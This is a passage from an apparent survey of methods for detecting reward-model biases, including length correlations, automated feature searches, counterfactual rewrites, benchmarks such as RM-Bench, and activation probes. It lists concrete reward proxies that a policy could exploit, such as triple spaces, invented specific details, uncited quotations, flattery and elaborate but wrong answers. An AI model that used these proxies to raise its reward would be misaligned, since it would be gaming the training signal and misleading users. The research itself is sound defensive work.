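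Selecting the best of many responses amplifies even a weak correlation such as −0.228. If rewards and lengths roughly follow a joint normal distribution, the best of 64 responses has a reward about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean and an expected length about half a standard deviation below the mean. The measured effects on quality were mixed and mostly small. With the AllenAI model, the accuracy of the selected GSM8K answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. In length-adjusted AlpacaEval comparisons, the corrected selections lost slightly to the uncorrected ones for two reward models, beat them slightly for two and tied for one. A different correction, which removes a length direction from the reward model's internal activations, brought all five AlpacaEval correlations closer to zero.

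Even before correction, these correlations are far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found in 2023. Developers of newer reward models have curated their data to remove the preference for long answers, which probably explains part of the drop. But DeBERTa's correlations are also only 0.168 and 0.297 without that curation, so the choice of prompts and responses probably matters too.

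### Curved relationships and features that occur together

A correlation coefficient measures how well a straight line fits the data, but reward may not rise linearly with length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. The curve climbed steeply for short responses, flattened for longer ones and sometimes dipped slightly at the end. Such a reward model would seem strongly biased on a sample of short answers and almost unbiased on a sample of long ones.

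Zhao and colleagues also used a simple check that needs no curve, which was to report accuracy separately for pairs in which the chosen response was longer and for the rest. The chosen response was longer in 58% of their test pairs, so a model that always picks the longer response would score 58% overall. The separate figures reveal the reliance on length that this overall score hides, because the model would get every pair in the first group right and every other pair wrong. A gap between the groups is still only a correlation, since the pairs in which the shorter response won may be harder for other reasons.

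Length also tends to correlate with other features. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that a language-model judge classified as endorsing the poster's behaviour were 73 characters shorter than the others after controlling for differences between models. The gap grew to 125 characters after also controlling for differences between posts.

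The researchers also measured flattery with a separate yes-or-no verdict on whether the poster was at fault. On its own, a flattering verdict was not reliably associated with response length. When the regression included both measures of flattery, a flattering verdict was associated with responses about 17 characters longer, a difference that was only just statistically significant. A coefficient therefore depends on which other features the analysis includes, and a reward model that seems to favour short answers to such posts might in fact favour agreement.

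### Proposing features and testing them on held-out data

Analyses of length begin with a feature that somebody already suspects. UNMASK, an August 2026 procedure by Ravuru and Srivastava, automates the search for such features. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes recurring surface patterns that the task doesn't logically require. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. One rule returns true when the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise. Because a program evaluates the rules, each rule always gives the same answer on the same text.

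On MultiNLI, a dataset of premises and hypotheses, the model proposed 625 patterns. Removing those with near-duplicate descriptions left 395. A second model then checked whether each pattern's line of code matched its description and sent faulty ones back for repair, which left 301. Merging patterns that had similar descriptions and were true of mostly the same examples left 172.

Next, the procedure measures how strongly each rule is associated with each label, using the odds ratio. This is the odds that the rule is true among examples with the label, divided by the odds among all other examples, so a ratio of 1 means no association. For example, the rule for negation words is true of 31.6% of contradictions and about 14% (inferred from its other reported statistics) of other pairs. The odds are 0.316/0.684, or 0.46, for contradictions and about 0.16 for other pairs, which gives an odds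 ratio of 2.86.

UNMASK tests 172 rules against three labels, which makes 516 associations, so it replaces the usual 5% threshold with a stricter one that limits the expected share of false discoveries. It also splits the examples into two sets, searches for associations in one, and keeps only those that reappear in the other. Ravuru and Srivastava removed rules that were nearly always true or predicted the label poorly, grouped rules that tended to be true together, and then kept the ten with the best combined scores.

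Rules can capture many things that word counts can't, such as the overlap between two sentences or the number of items in a list. The researchers compared the two approaches on online comments labelled for toxicity. The ten most informative single words were all insults. UNMASK's ten rules included terms for six of the eight demographic groups that human annotators had marked in the data. A classifier that treats a mention of such a group as a sign of toxicity will misjudge harmless comments.

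### From a correlation to use by a model

The ten MultiNLI rules describe the data, so Ravuru and Srivastava tested which of the rules two trained classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, also used. They first looked at examples where a rule applied but the label it usually goes with was wrong. For example, if a classifier relies on negation, it should wrongly answer "contradiction" more often for pairs that contain a negation. All ten rules passed this screen on both classifiers.

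The next test edited each pattern out of example texts. A program confirmed that each rewrite no longer satisfied the rule, and a language model checked that the meaning was unchanged. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept their label. A rule counted as used if removing the pattern caused a statistically significant drop of more than three percentage points in the classifier's probability for the associated label. By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten rules and RoBERTa used six, so four rules that predicted RoBERTa's mistakes did not count as used. Correlation with a model's own errors is more direct evidence than correlation with labels in the data, but it was still misleading for some rules.

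The rule with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, failed on both classifiers. It looks for a word like "always" in the premise and one like "never" in the hypothesis. Removing this pattern still lowered the probability of contradiction by a reported average of 7.4 points, well over the three-point minimum, so the rule presumably failed on statistical significance. Only 1% of contradictions fit the rule, which left few examples to rewrite. The classifiers may therefore have used it a little. There is firmer evidence that RoBERTa did not use the three rules that only BERT used, since their effects on RoBERTa were below three points in every training run.

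The gap between correlation and use was clearest in sentiment classification, where BERT used none of the 13 rules that had enough examples to test, although words such as "terrible" and "superb" had odds ratios averaging about 5. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the task measures. The rewrites also had to preserve the sentiment, so they would often have replaced "terrible" with another negative word, and a classifier that reads all negative words would hardly change its answer. The null result shows that BERT did not depend on particular words, but it may still have used vocabulary more broadly.

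### UNMASK on a reward model benchmark

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on RewardBench2, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model ranks a better response above worse ones. They treated each prompt with its chosen and rejected response as one example and searched the benchmark's six subsets separately.

In the Safety subset, apologetic refusals were strongly associated with the chosen response (odds ratio 161). In Focus, nine of the ten leading features concerned length, formatting or other structure rather than particular words. In Math, the chosen responses tended to open like a lesson, and in Factuality the main signal was Markdown headers. Even Ties, which is built in a way that should not favour any surface feature, showed an association with length (odds ratio 2.0). In Precise IF, which tests whether responses follow exact instructions, none of the 95 candidate rules survived.

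The researchers describe these results as recovering known biases of reward models, but they ran no reward model on the benchmark and edited none of its responses, so the associations are properties of the benchmark. Some may not be spurious, since refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request. The associations still affect what a benchmark score means, because a reward model could do well on Safety simply by giving apologies higher scores.

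Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the Precise IF subset, for which the result was empty, may contain no surface signal or may contain one that their rules can't express, such as a confident tone.

### Learning the features from preference data

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) look for such features without writing rules. They start with text embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a text's content and style. For each pair, they subtract the embedding of response B from that of response A. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks such a list into components, to rebuild the difference from 32 components, about four of which are active for a typical pair.

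A language model reads five pairs in which a component is strongly active and describes the difference in plain words, such as "uses emojis". A second language model then applies the description to 300 other pairs. If its answers don't match the component's activity, the researchers drop the description.

So far the method has ignored which response people chose. These steps already reveal which preferences a dataset can measure. If both responses in every pair are formal, no number of raters will reveal whether people prefer formality. To find the preferences that raters expressed, Movva and colleagues fit a separate regression for each component:

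P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γd),

where σ is the logistic function, z is the component's activity, d is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are fitted numbers. A positive β means that people chose responses with the feature more often than their length alone would predict. The researchers convert β into an average change in predicted win rate. Some of the results from seven datasets were:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
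|---|---|---|
| LMArena | headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | uncertain or evasive instead of direct | −14 |
| PRISM | neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 |

The last row shows how such numbers can mislead when read literally. Three-quarters of the Community Alignment raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain the result. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. A reward model trained on these pairs could still learn to give lower scores to any answer that mentions sustainability, even when the user asked about it. The researchers note that a model can learn a feature that did not cause people's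 choices.

Preferences also conflicted between datasets and between people. Raters tended to favor an informal tone in LMArena and disfavor it in PRISM. Developers often mix several datasets, and combining these two could nearly cancel out the opposing associations, even though each is clear in its own dataset. Within Community Alignment, raters disagreed most about lists versus paragraphs, with most preferring lists and an estimated 18% preferring paragraphs.

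A model using only the components predicted people's choices with an average score of 0.672, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A reward model trained on the full text averaged 0.766. On average, the components achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. This does not show that they account for 67% of the reward model's reasoning, since two models can predict the same choices from different features.

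The researchers also tested for a causal effect on LMArena by changing the training data. They took up to 1,000 pairs in which people had most clearly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, swapped the labels and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the Safety subset of RewardBench2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%, and hardly changed on the other subsets. The pairs the method identified therefore affected the reward model. But swapping a label reverses the preference on every difference between the two answers, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the refusal.

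A method with 32 components is poorly suited to detecting rare habits. With four active at a time, the average component is active in one of every eight pairs, so a word like "goblin" is unlikely to get a component of its own. The embeddings probably don't encode whether an answer is correct, which is one reason the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers. The adjustment for length assumes a linear relationship, so if the true relationship is curved, some of the effect of length may be mistaken for a preference for features such as concrete detail.

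### Rewards for the style of particular models

A response can also resemble a particular language model's writing without containing any one telltale word. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether reward models favour such resemblance. They measured it as the log probability of the response under a given language model, divided by the response's length in bytes, because different models split text into tokens differently.

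Plain, predictable text is probable under every model, so the raw figure is a poor measure of any one style. Fein and colleagues therefore subtract the median figure for a panel of other models. The difference is high when a response is more typical of, say, a Qwen model than of the rest. The researchers then compare this difference with the reward using Spearman correlation, which uses ranks instead of raw values.

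The study used ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, five reward models, and 4,800 responses to 2,400 real user prompts. The average absolute correlation between style and reward rank across the ten language models ranged from 0.08 to 0.12, depending on the reward model. For every reward model, some language models had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. Squaring the correlations gives a rough estimate that style accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average and 4% to 16% in the strongest cases.

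Because the average ignores signs, even pure noise would make it positive, but only about 0.01 with 4,800 independent responses. The correlations also persisted when the researchers changed the panel, the type of correlation and the length adjustment, so they are unlikely to be an artefact of one formula.

The cause of these correlations is harder to establish. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models may recognise the styles of the language models that wrote much of their training data. But if a capable model tends to write better answers, responses typical of it may earn high rewards because they are good. The correlations also pool responses to different prompts. If Qwen models predict text about programming especially well and a reward model gives programming answers high scores, predictability and reward will correlate even if the reward model never scores a Qwen-like answer higher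 than another answer to the same prompt. Comparing only answers to the same prompt would remove the effect of differences between prompts, but not the effect of answer quality.

The measure also requires the probability that a language model assigns to each token. Fein and colleagues think it plausible that reward models respond to the styles of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as well, since text from those models is common in preference data, but they couldn't check this because they had no access to those models' token probabilities.

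## Experiments that change one feature of a response

Researchers can separate a style's effect on reward from the effect of the quality that tends to accompany it by editing only the style of a response. If they bold some words in an answer without changing the wording and score it again, any change in reward must come from the formatting.

### Counterfactual pairs and bias strength

A counterfactual pair consists of two versions of one response that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use such pairs to define a reward model's bias strength towards a feature A:

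bias strength(A) = E[R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)].

Here x is a prompt, y₁ is a response with feature A, y₀ is the same response without it, and E is the average over prompts and pairs. Unlike the gap R₁ − R₀ that OpenAI measured for "goblin", bias strength is meant to exclude any reward for features that usually accompany A.

Correcting a mistake should also raise the reward, so a positive bias strength does not make a feature a proxy. Wang and colleagues therefore show the same pairs to a judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and record how often it prefers the version with the feature, counting a tie as half. They call a feature a bias if its bias strength is above zero and the judge prefers the version with it less than half the time. This definition misses any error that the judge shares with the reward model.

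*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier test that used only win rates. The researchers took responses containing one of six patterns, such as bold text, lists or emojis, and removed the pattern to make 200 pairs for each. A model with no formatting bias should choose the formatted version about half the time. The reward model FsfairX chose it in 95.5% of pairs for bold text and 15% for emojis. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove other biases, still chose bold text in 77.5% of pairs, and it chose lists in 84%, up from 68.5% for FsfairX. However, a win rate does not measure the size of a preference. A reward model that gave every bold answer an extra 0.01 would choose the bold version every time, but the bonus would hardly affect training.

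Zhang and colleagues also used such pairs as training data. They removed every example with bold text from a preference dataset, then added pairs in which the bold version won. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the new reward model preferred the bold version 88% of the time, up from 57.5%. The added pairs differ only in the bold text, whereas ordinary pairs differ in many ways that could explain the rater's choice.

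### A search that proposes its own features

Wang and colleagues searched Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that led the RewardBench2 benchmark at the time, for biases that nobody had listed in advance. They wrote 20 topics, such as drafting a workplace email or asking about made-up events, and had language models generate prompts for each.

Six open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. The researchers then gave another language model several answers to the same prompt, with their scores, and it proposed features that might explain the differences. They reversed the scores they showed it and asked what the low-scoring answers had in common, to steer it towards features that look undesirable. They also did not mention reward models, because it might have repeated biases described in its training data.

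After merging similar proposals, the search had up to 64 candidate features per topic. To test each one, GPT-5 mini added it to existing responses while changing as little else as possible. The search dropped the candidates with the lowest bias strength and those with the highest judge approval. From the rest, it kept those that best combined high reward with low judge approval. A language model wrote four variations on each remaining candidate, and the next round tested them on new prompts. After five rounds, at most ten candidates remained.

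The researchers validated the candidates on prompts not used in the search, with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast as rewriters. They applied a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of candidates, then removed duplicates and features that people would not mind. This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. To pass a final test on new prompts, a candidate had to show a statistically significant effect with at least two of the three rewriters. Ten of the 17 passed for both the reward model and the judge. Of the other seven, two failed for both, two failed only for the reward model, and three failed only for the judge.

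| Topic | Feature added | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinions | triple spaces between words | +1.27 | +1.20 | +1.00 | 2% |
| Made-up events | uncited quotation from a named official or agency | +1.29 | +1.24 | +1.10 | 8–18% |
| Conspiracy theories | advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | +2.80 | +3.20 | +2.46 | 17–26% |
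| AI consciousness | claim to learn continuously | +0.84 | +0.95 | +0.57 | 11–12% |
| Python debugging | "Hope this helps!" at the end | +0.96 | +0.93 | +0.88 | 50% |
| TikTok ideas | long bullets instead of short lines | +6.37 | +0.27 | +0.99 | 18–33% |

The three middle columns give the bias strength with each rewriter. The first four features passed the final test. "Hope this helps!" failed because it did not affect the judge's preference, and long bullets failed because their effect varied too much between rewriters.

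Wang and colleagues found the bias toward triple spaces the most surprising. Checks found no triple spaces in the sampled responses, so neither a word count nor a correlation could have revealed the bias. The search reached it by accident, after a typing error in one sampled answer led to the candidate "minor spelling or typographical errors". That feature lowered the reward by 0.40, and a variation with repeated words lowered it by 0.76. The next variation, extra spacing, raised the reward by 0.91 and was followed by triple spacing. Testing only the first proposals would have missed the bias. In a separate test with planted preferences, the first proposals worked best for features that some, but not all, of the sampled responses contained. A policy might never exploit the bias toward triple spaces, because the model it starts from almost never writes them.

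The quotation bias is more worrying, because language models do invent facts. Wang and colleagues suspected that it was part of a broader bias, so they handwrote a new feature that called for specific, subtly false details about the made-up event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the result only 15.6% of the time. A search can therefore find a real bias but describe it too narrowly. A developer who penalised only uncited quotations would leave the reward for other invented details in place.

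### The same feature on different kinds of prompt

Wang and colleagues also measured familiar formatting features on two sets of prompts. On 512 prompts from a broad mix of datasets, list formatting added 0.02 to the reward on average, with a margin of error of 0.14. On 64 requests for guides to everyday tasks it added 2.30, with a margin of 0.28. The Bradley-Terry formula converts these differences into probabilities:

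1 / (1 + exp(−0.02)) ≈ 0.50 and 1 / (1 + exp(−2.30)) ≈ 0.91.

If the rewards of two responses differ by exactly these amounts, the reward model predicts that a rater would choose the list about 50% of the time on a broad prompt and 91% on a how-to prompt. The effects on training differ even more. With β at 0.5 and other rewards equal, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a list by about 1.04 on the broad prompt and about 100 on the how-to prompt.

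Lists could still affect the reward on broad prompts despite the average of 0.02, because increases on some prompts can cancel decreases on others. If a tenth of those prompts were how-to requests on which lists raised the reward by 2.30, lists would have to lower it by about 0.23 on the rest to produce the same average.

Lists often make instructions easier to follow, so part of the 2.30 is probably deserved. Triple spaces are a clearer case, since they improve no kind of answer. Wang and colleagues measured their effect on all 20 topics, and some of the results were:

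| Topic | Bias strength of triple spaces |
|---|---|
| Affirming a conspiracy theory | +2.37 |
| The model's consciousness | +2.31 |
| Medical advice | +1.09 |
| How-to guides | +0.25 |
| School mathematics | −1.42 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 |
| Workplace emails | −3.68 |

The plain average over the 20 topics is only 0.07. A test that mixed the topics equally would have suggested that triple spaces barely affected the reward model's scores, although they raised scores strongly on some topics and lowered them strongly on others. A proxy can exist for only one kind of prompt, so researchers need to measure bias strength separately for each kind. This requires more tests, which increases the risk of false positives.

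### Comparing model preferences with human ones

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used people instead of an AI judge. The researchers tested five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o produce a base response and a version with more of the feature. Three people chose between the two versions, and the majority set the standard. The study reports two numbers for each feature:

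skew = (1/N) Σ mᵢ and miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|.

Here N is the number of pairs, mᵢ is 1 if the model prefers the version with more of the feature and 0 otherwise, and hᵢ is defined the same way for the human majority.

The four reward models in the study disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was over 50% for vagueness and jargon. It was lowest for list structure, at 12.6%, because people usually chose the list version, as the models did 89.5% of the time. A model's strong preference for a feature is therefore not an error in itself.

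For flattery, the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but disagreed with them on 40.6% of individual pairs. Two raters who each chose the flattering version half the time, independently of each other, would disagree on 50%. The models' choices therefore had little relation to people's, despite the similar overall rates. Some of the disagreement also comes from noise in the human standard, since one person's vote can decide a majority of three.

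Across the edited pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices, so the models favoured features that people, if anything, slightly disliked. The models' training data only weakly supported this preference. When just one of two responses in the data contained jargon, raters had chosen that response 54.4% of the time. The comparison is not exact, though, because people notice a feature more easily when it is the main difference between two responses, and may then judge it more harshly.

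The study also tested three language models as judges. They chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

The researchers tried to reduce the biases by retraining the reward models on pairs in which the rejected response had gained one of the features. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because the models improved on vagueness and jargon. But miscalibration rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery and from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure. The models had not favoured these two features more than people did, so training against them overcorrected. A developer should therefore compare a reward model's preferences with people's before trying to remove a bias.

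### Style against correctness

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a reward model's preference for a style can outweigh a mistake, or matters only when two answers are equally good. The researchers collected a good and a bad response to each of 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, code, mathematics and safety. For most prompts the bad response contained an error, and for the safety prompts it was harmful or refused a harmless request. GPT-4o then produced three versions of each response: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting.

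Each prompt gives nine comparisons of a good response with a bad one. The styles match in three of them, the good response has the more elaborate style in the three "easy" ones, and the bad response does in the three "hard" ones. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score to 4.66.

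One of the best reward models of 2024 got 46.6% of the hard comparisons right, where the bad answer has the more elaborate style. This is worse than guessing. More recently, *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reward models on the hard comparisons and found accuracies from 44.6% to 60.0%, with a mean of 52.5%. Editing the models' final scoring layer raised the mean to 60.8%. Four of the five models come from work published in 2024, and the newest had the highest accuracy, so the mean probably understates recent progress. But even the newest model, before editing, scored the bad answer higher in 40% of the hard comparisons.

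The RM-Bench styles differ in several features at once. In the general-knowledge part, good responses averaged 40 tokens in the concise version and 423 in the Markdown version. GPT-4o made the concise versions by summarising, so they also lost explanations that a reader might want. Even removing Markdown shortened the mathematics responses from 720 to 500 tokens. The benchmark can show that a reward model prefers an elaborate wrong answer to a plain right one, but not whether length, formatting or detail caused the preference.

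Much smaller changes can also affect a ranking. In *reWordBench* (2025), changing the format of answers to mathematical problems cut a reward model's ranking accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

### Searching for biases in AI judges

Developers also use language models as judges that compare responses directly, both to label preference data and to evaluate other models. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searches for features that mislead these judges, starting with seven known biases. A larger model, called the teacher, rewrites the worse response in each pair to display one of the biases, and the judge then chooses a response and explains its choice. When the judge chooses wrongly, it has to justify its reasoning further, and the teacher uses these justifications to identify new biases.

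The teacher then adds each new bias to the worse responses in JudgeBench, a collection of pairs with objectively correct answers. The search keeps the bias if the judge's error rate rises. It kept between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven open models, and the rewrites raised the error rate by 6.9 percentage points on average.

Both results are probably too high. The search keeps a bias if errors rise at all, so a bias with no effect would pass about half the time by chance. Lai and colleagues also measured the average rise on the same pairs they had used to select the biases.

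They checked two other explanations for the errors. One was that the teacher had corrected some of the wrong answers while rewriting them. The share of supposedly worse responses with correct answers rose only from 6.6% to 8.5%, too little to explain most of the effect.

The other was length. On a more general benchmark, rewriting raised a Llama model's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. Cutting the rewritten responses to about their original length lowered it to 27.9%. For a Mistral model, the three figures were 34.7%, 54.7% and 36.1%. Lai and colleagues conclude that length was not the key factor, because the error rates stayed above their original levels. But shortening the responses removed 86% of the increase for Llama and 93% for Mistral. Shortening may also have cut off the text that displayed the bias, so the test doesn't show how much of the effect was due to length.

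The biases can carry over to other judges. Lai and colleagues used ten biases they had found in a 1.5-billion-parameter model to build a harder version of JudgeBench, on which GPT-4o chose the wrong response 74.7% of the time. They kept only rewrites that fooled another model twice, so GPT-4o's error rate on ordinary pairs would be much lower.

### Explaining individual scores

He, Wu and colleagues (*RewardExplainer*, 2026) try to explain why a reward model scored one response to a prompt higher than another. They train a language model to name features that are stronger in the higher-scoring response. A rewriter then adds each feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it.

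The researchers trained the explainer on explanations that had passed both tests, so that it learned from the reward model's actual behaviour. After this training, 38% to 48% of explanations passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the explainer. Without this training, 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed. If rewriting moved rewards up and down at random, a feature with no effect would pass both tests about a quarter of the time. A single pass is therefore weak evidence, and a plausible explanation of a score is more likely than not to fail.

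From 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six likely proxies. They illustrated the proxies with variations on the answer "You can expect around 70% accuracy." One variation repeats the statement in other words. Another replaces "can" with "should" to sound more decisive, and a third adds a confidence of "roughly 80–90%" that nothing in the question supports.

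He and colleagues then retrained the reward model to prefer good answers over worse ones that displayed these proxies. Its accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement did not depend on targeting the proxies. On another benchmark of judging biases, the targeted data raised accuracy from 69.0% to 74.5%, while ordinary data raised it only to 70.1%.

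### What else a rewrite changes

In all these experiments, the rewriter may change more than the target feature. In one example from He and colleagues, the question was "Why can cattle fly?" and the original answer claimed in passing that cattle have "wings or the ability to fly". To test whether the reward model favours direct answers, the rewriter added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the reward rose from 0.30 to 3.03. But the edit also gave a confused answer a clear and correct opening, which should earn a higher reward.

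Length may similarly confound Wang and colleagues' test of mental health advice. In one example, the original response was "I can't help with that," and the rewriter more than tripled its length by adding a 13-word sentence that recommended professional help. The reward model may have favoured the advice, or it may have favoured any longer reply. Adding an unrelated sentence of the same length to the same refusals would help distinguish these explanations.

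Wang and colleagues told the rewriters to preserve length and tone, and not to correct mistakes unless the feature required it. A language model then graded samples of the pairs for unnecessary changes, and at least 78% of each rewriter's pairs received the top grade. Another model guessed the target feature from a pair and came close in 93% of cases. These checks would catch a careless rewrite, but a grader may overlook small changes that a reward model responds to.

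Using three rewriters is a stronger precaution. With long bullets for TikTok ideas, GPT-5 mini's rewrites raised the reward by 6.37, while those of the other two raised it by 0.27 and 0.99. Most of the 6.37 increase must therefore come from how GPT-5 mini made the edit. GPT-5 mini also gave the highest bias strength for 12 of the 17 final candidates. It may add features more emphatically. But it was also the only rewriter used during the search, which would have selected features that score well partly because of GPT-5 mini's other changes, so the later test with all three rewriters was essential.

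Using several rewriters does not reveal a habit that they all share, such as correcting spelling. For some features, a program can avoid this problem by making the edit itself. For example, it can triple every space or delete every bold marker without changing any words. A program can also check an edit made by a language model, as in UNMASK. But no simple program can make an answer vaguer or more flattering, or check that such an edit changed nothing else.

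*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes correcting for these cases by rewriting the response twice. Suppose a reward model ignores sentiment but adds 0.5 for correct spelling, and a negative film review with typing errors scores 1.0. A language model rewrites it as a positive review and also corrects the spelling, so the new version scores 1.5. Comparing these two versions wrongly suggests that positive sentiment is worth 0.5. If the language model then rewrites the positive review as a negative one, the spelling stays correct and the score remains 1.5. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives the correct value for sentiment, which is zero.

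Write Re(y, 1) for a rewrite of response y that adds the feature and Re(y, 0) for one that removes it. For a response that lacks the feature, the estimate is

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)),

and for a response that has it,

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

The average over all responses estimates the feature's effect on the reward. Reber and colleagues also report separate results for responses that have the feature and responses that lack it, because removing the feature may change the reward by a different amount than adding it.

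The second rewrite matters most when nearly all the original responses lack the feature. In the spelling example, rewriting only once overstates the value of positive sentiment by 0.5 for negative reviews and understates it by 0.5 for positive ones, so the errors cancel if there are equal numbers of each. Wang and colleagues mostly compared original responses that lacked the feature with versions that had it, so any general improvement by the rewriter would have increased the bias strength. Some of the originals probably had plenty of room for improvement, since they came from a model with only one billion parameters.

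A second rewrite that restores the target feature can also show whether rewriting changes anything else. If it changed only that feature, the second rewrite would return rewards to their original values. Reber and colleagues tried this with sentiment on a set of human preference data, and the distribution of rewards shifted from the original, so the rewriter had changed something else.

The double rewrite provably gives an unbiased estimate under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature, and the reward for those side effects must simply add to the reward for everything else. The second assumption fails if, for example, the feature under test is formality and the reward model rewards correct spelling more in a formal answer than in a casual one.

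The first assumption is doubtful for vagueness, one of the features for which *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used double rewrites. Making an answer vague removes facts, and a rewriter given only the vague version has to supply new ones to make it specific again. Some of those facts may be wrong. People who noticed the errors would prefer the vague version for its accuracy, and the experiment would count this as a preference for vagueness.

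## Probes and other readings of a reward model's internals

A researcher can also edit the reward model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model reads a text, without changing the response itself. The final layer turns the last of these lists into the reward. If one direction in the activations tracks response length, the researcher can remove that direction and see which rewards change.

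### Building a probe and removing its direction

In March 2026 Fein and colleagues did this with difference-of-means probes. To build one for length, they took pairs of correct answers to the same question, one verbose and one concise, and recorded the final-layer activations at the last token of each. If μ₊ is the average for the verbose answers and μ₋ the average for the concise ones, the probe is

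p = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖,

the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1. For any activations h, the product p·h (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) measures how far h lies in the direction of the probe. Removing the direction gives

h′ = h − α(p·h)p,

where α is the strength of the removal. Fein and colleagues normally set it to 1, which removes the whole component.

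Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example:

| Answer | h | p·h | h′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, verbose | (4, 5) | 6.4 | (0.16, −0.12) |
| Question 1, concise | (1, 3) | 3.0 | (−0.80, 0.60) |
| Question 2, verbose | (6, 7) | 9.2 | (0.48, −0.36) |
| Question 2, concise | (3, 1) | 2.6 | (1.44, −1.08) |

The verbose answers average (5, 6) and the concise ones (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so p is (0.6, 0.8). Both verbose answers have a higher p·h than both concise ones, so the probe separates the two groups perfectly. After removing the component along p, both groups average (0.32, −0.24).

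### Readable features and used features

A perfect probe does not show that length affects the reward. If the final layer outputs the first entry of h, verbose answers score 3 higher than concise ones on average, and the removal brings this gap to zero. If the final layer instead outputs four times the first entry minus three times the second, the four rewards are 1, −5, 3 and 9 both before and after the removal. The probe predicts length equally well in both cases because it depends only on the activations.

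In general, if the final layer multiplies h by a list of weights w, the removal changes the reward by −α(p·h)(w·p). The factor p·h measures how strongly the feature is present, and w·p measures how much the final layer uses it. Features with a large p·h and a small w·p should be common, because a reward model starts out as a language model, which has to represent length, topic and tone to predict the next word, whether or not they affect the reward.

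Removing a direction and measuring the change is therefore a stronger test than reading the feature, but it has to use new examples. On the pairs that produced the probe, removal always brings the average reward gap to zero. This gap is w·(μ₊ − μ₋), the bias strength of the previous section. Flaws in the pairs also distort the probe. For example, if the verbose answers are clearer as well as longer, the probe points partly towards clarity. When removal changes nothing, the reward model may still use the feature through another direction.

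### Length and over-correction

For the length test, Fein and colleagues had a Llama model solve school mathematics problems many times and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution equally often whether or not it has been expanded.

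They also measured how well a simple classifier could use the activations to tell verbose solutions from concise ones. The "readability" column gives the probability that the classifier ranks a random verbose solution above a random concise one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | Readability of length | Accuracy, concise | Accuracy, verbose | Accuracy, verbose, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
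| DeBERTa | 0.837 | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 1.000 | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 1.000 | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.996 | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.999 | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

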